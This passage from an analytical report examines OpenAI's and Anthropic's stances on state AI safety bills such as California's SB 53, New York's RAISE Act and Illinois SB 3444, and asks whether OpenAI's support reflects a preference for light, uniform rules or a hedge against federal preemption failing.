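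This report does not include the groups' total spending or the results for Bores and the other candidates they backed or opposed, because the searches did not cover campaign finance filings or the November results. The election results would be weak evidence of what the donors thought of the order, since candidates win and lose for many reasons. Two days before the vote, VandeHei and Allen (2026) predicted in *Behind the Curtain* that AI companies would face "a harsher Washington" afterward, and OpenAI was already planning for it.

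### Light rules or a hedge

OpenAI's conduct has two plausible explanations. It may accept light, uniform state rules and object only to the rest, or it may be working with the states in case Congress never passes preemption.

The bills OpenAI supported up to May mostly fit the first explanation. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act largely require what leading developers already did, and SB 3444 would have been lighter still. Lehane's warnings about policy creep also fit. The Illinois audits are harder to fit, because OpenAI endorsed them even though Kudon and others complained that they departed from the common template. A yearly check on whether it keeps its own promises is probably a modest cost for a company of OpenAI's size, so "light" still seems roughly right. "Uniform" fits less well, especially after OpenAI endorsed California bills on child safety and biological threats that went beyond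 what the three states shared.

OpenAI itself comes close to confirming the second explanation. Lehane presented state laws as the approach to take "in the absence of" a national framework. By June, Republican efforts to quickly override state laws seemed to have lost momentum, according to Semafor, so a company that wanted predictable rules had good reason to seek them elsewhere. OpenAI also kept asking for preemption after three large states had adopted similar laws, which it would have had less need to do if it had wanted only uniform state rules.

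I think the two explanations are best combined. Hedging explains why OpenAI worked with the states at all, and its preference for light, uniform rules explains most of its choices among bills. SB 3444 suggests public criticism mattered too, because OpenAI accepted stricter terms in May than it had sought in April.

Neither explanation fits Anthropic as well. It supported SB 53 before the order, opposed the liability shield in Illinois from the start and funded a campaign against preemption without safeguards. A company that was only hedging would probably not have funded that campaign, because it made a federal deal on the industry's terms less likely.

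Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI are not known to have taken a position on SB 315 in their own names. If NetChoice's letter reflected its members' views, some of them would not accept even a template that two of their largest competitors had endorsed.
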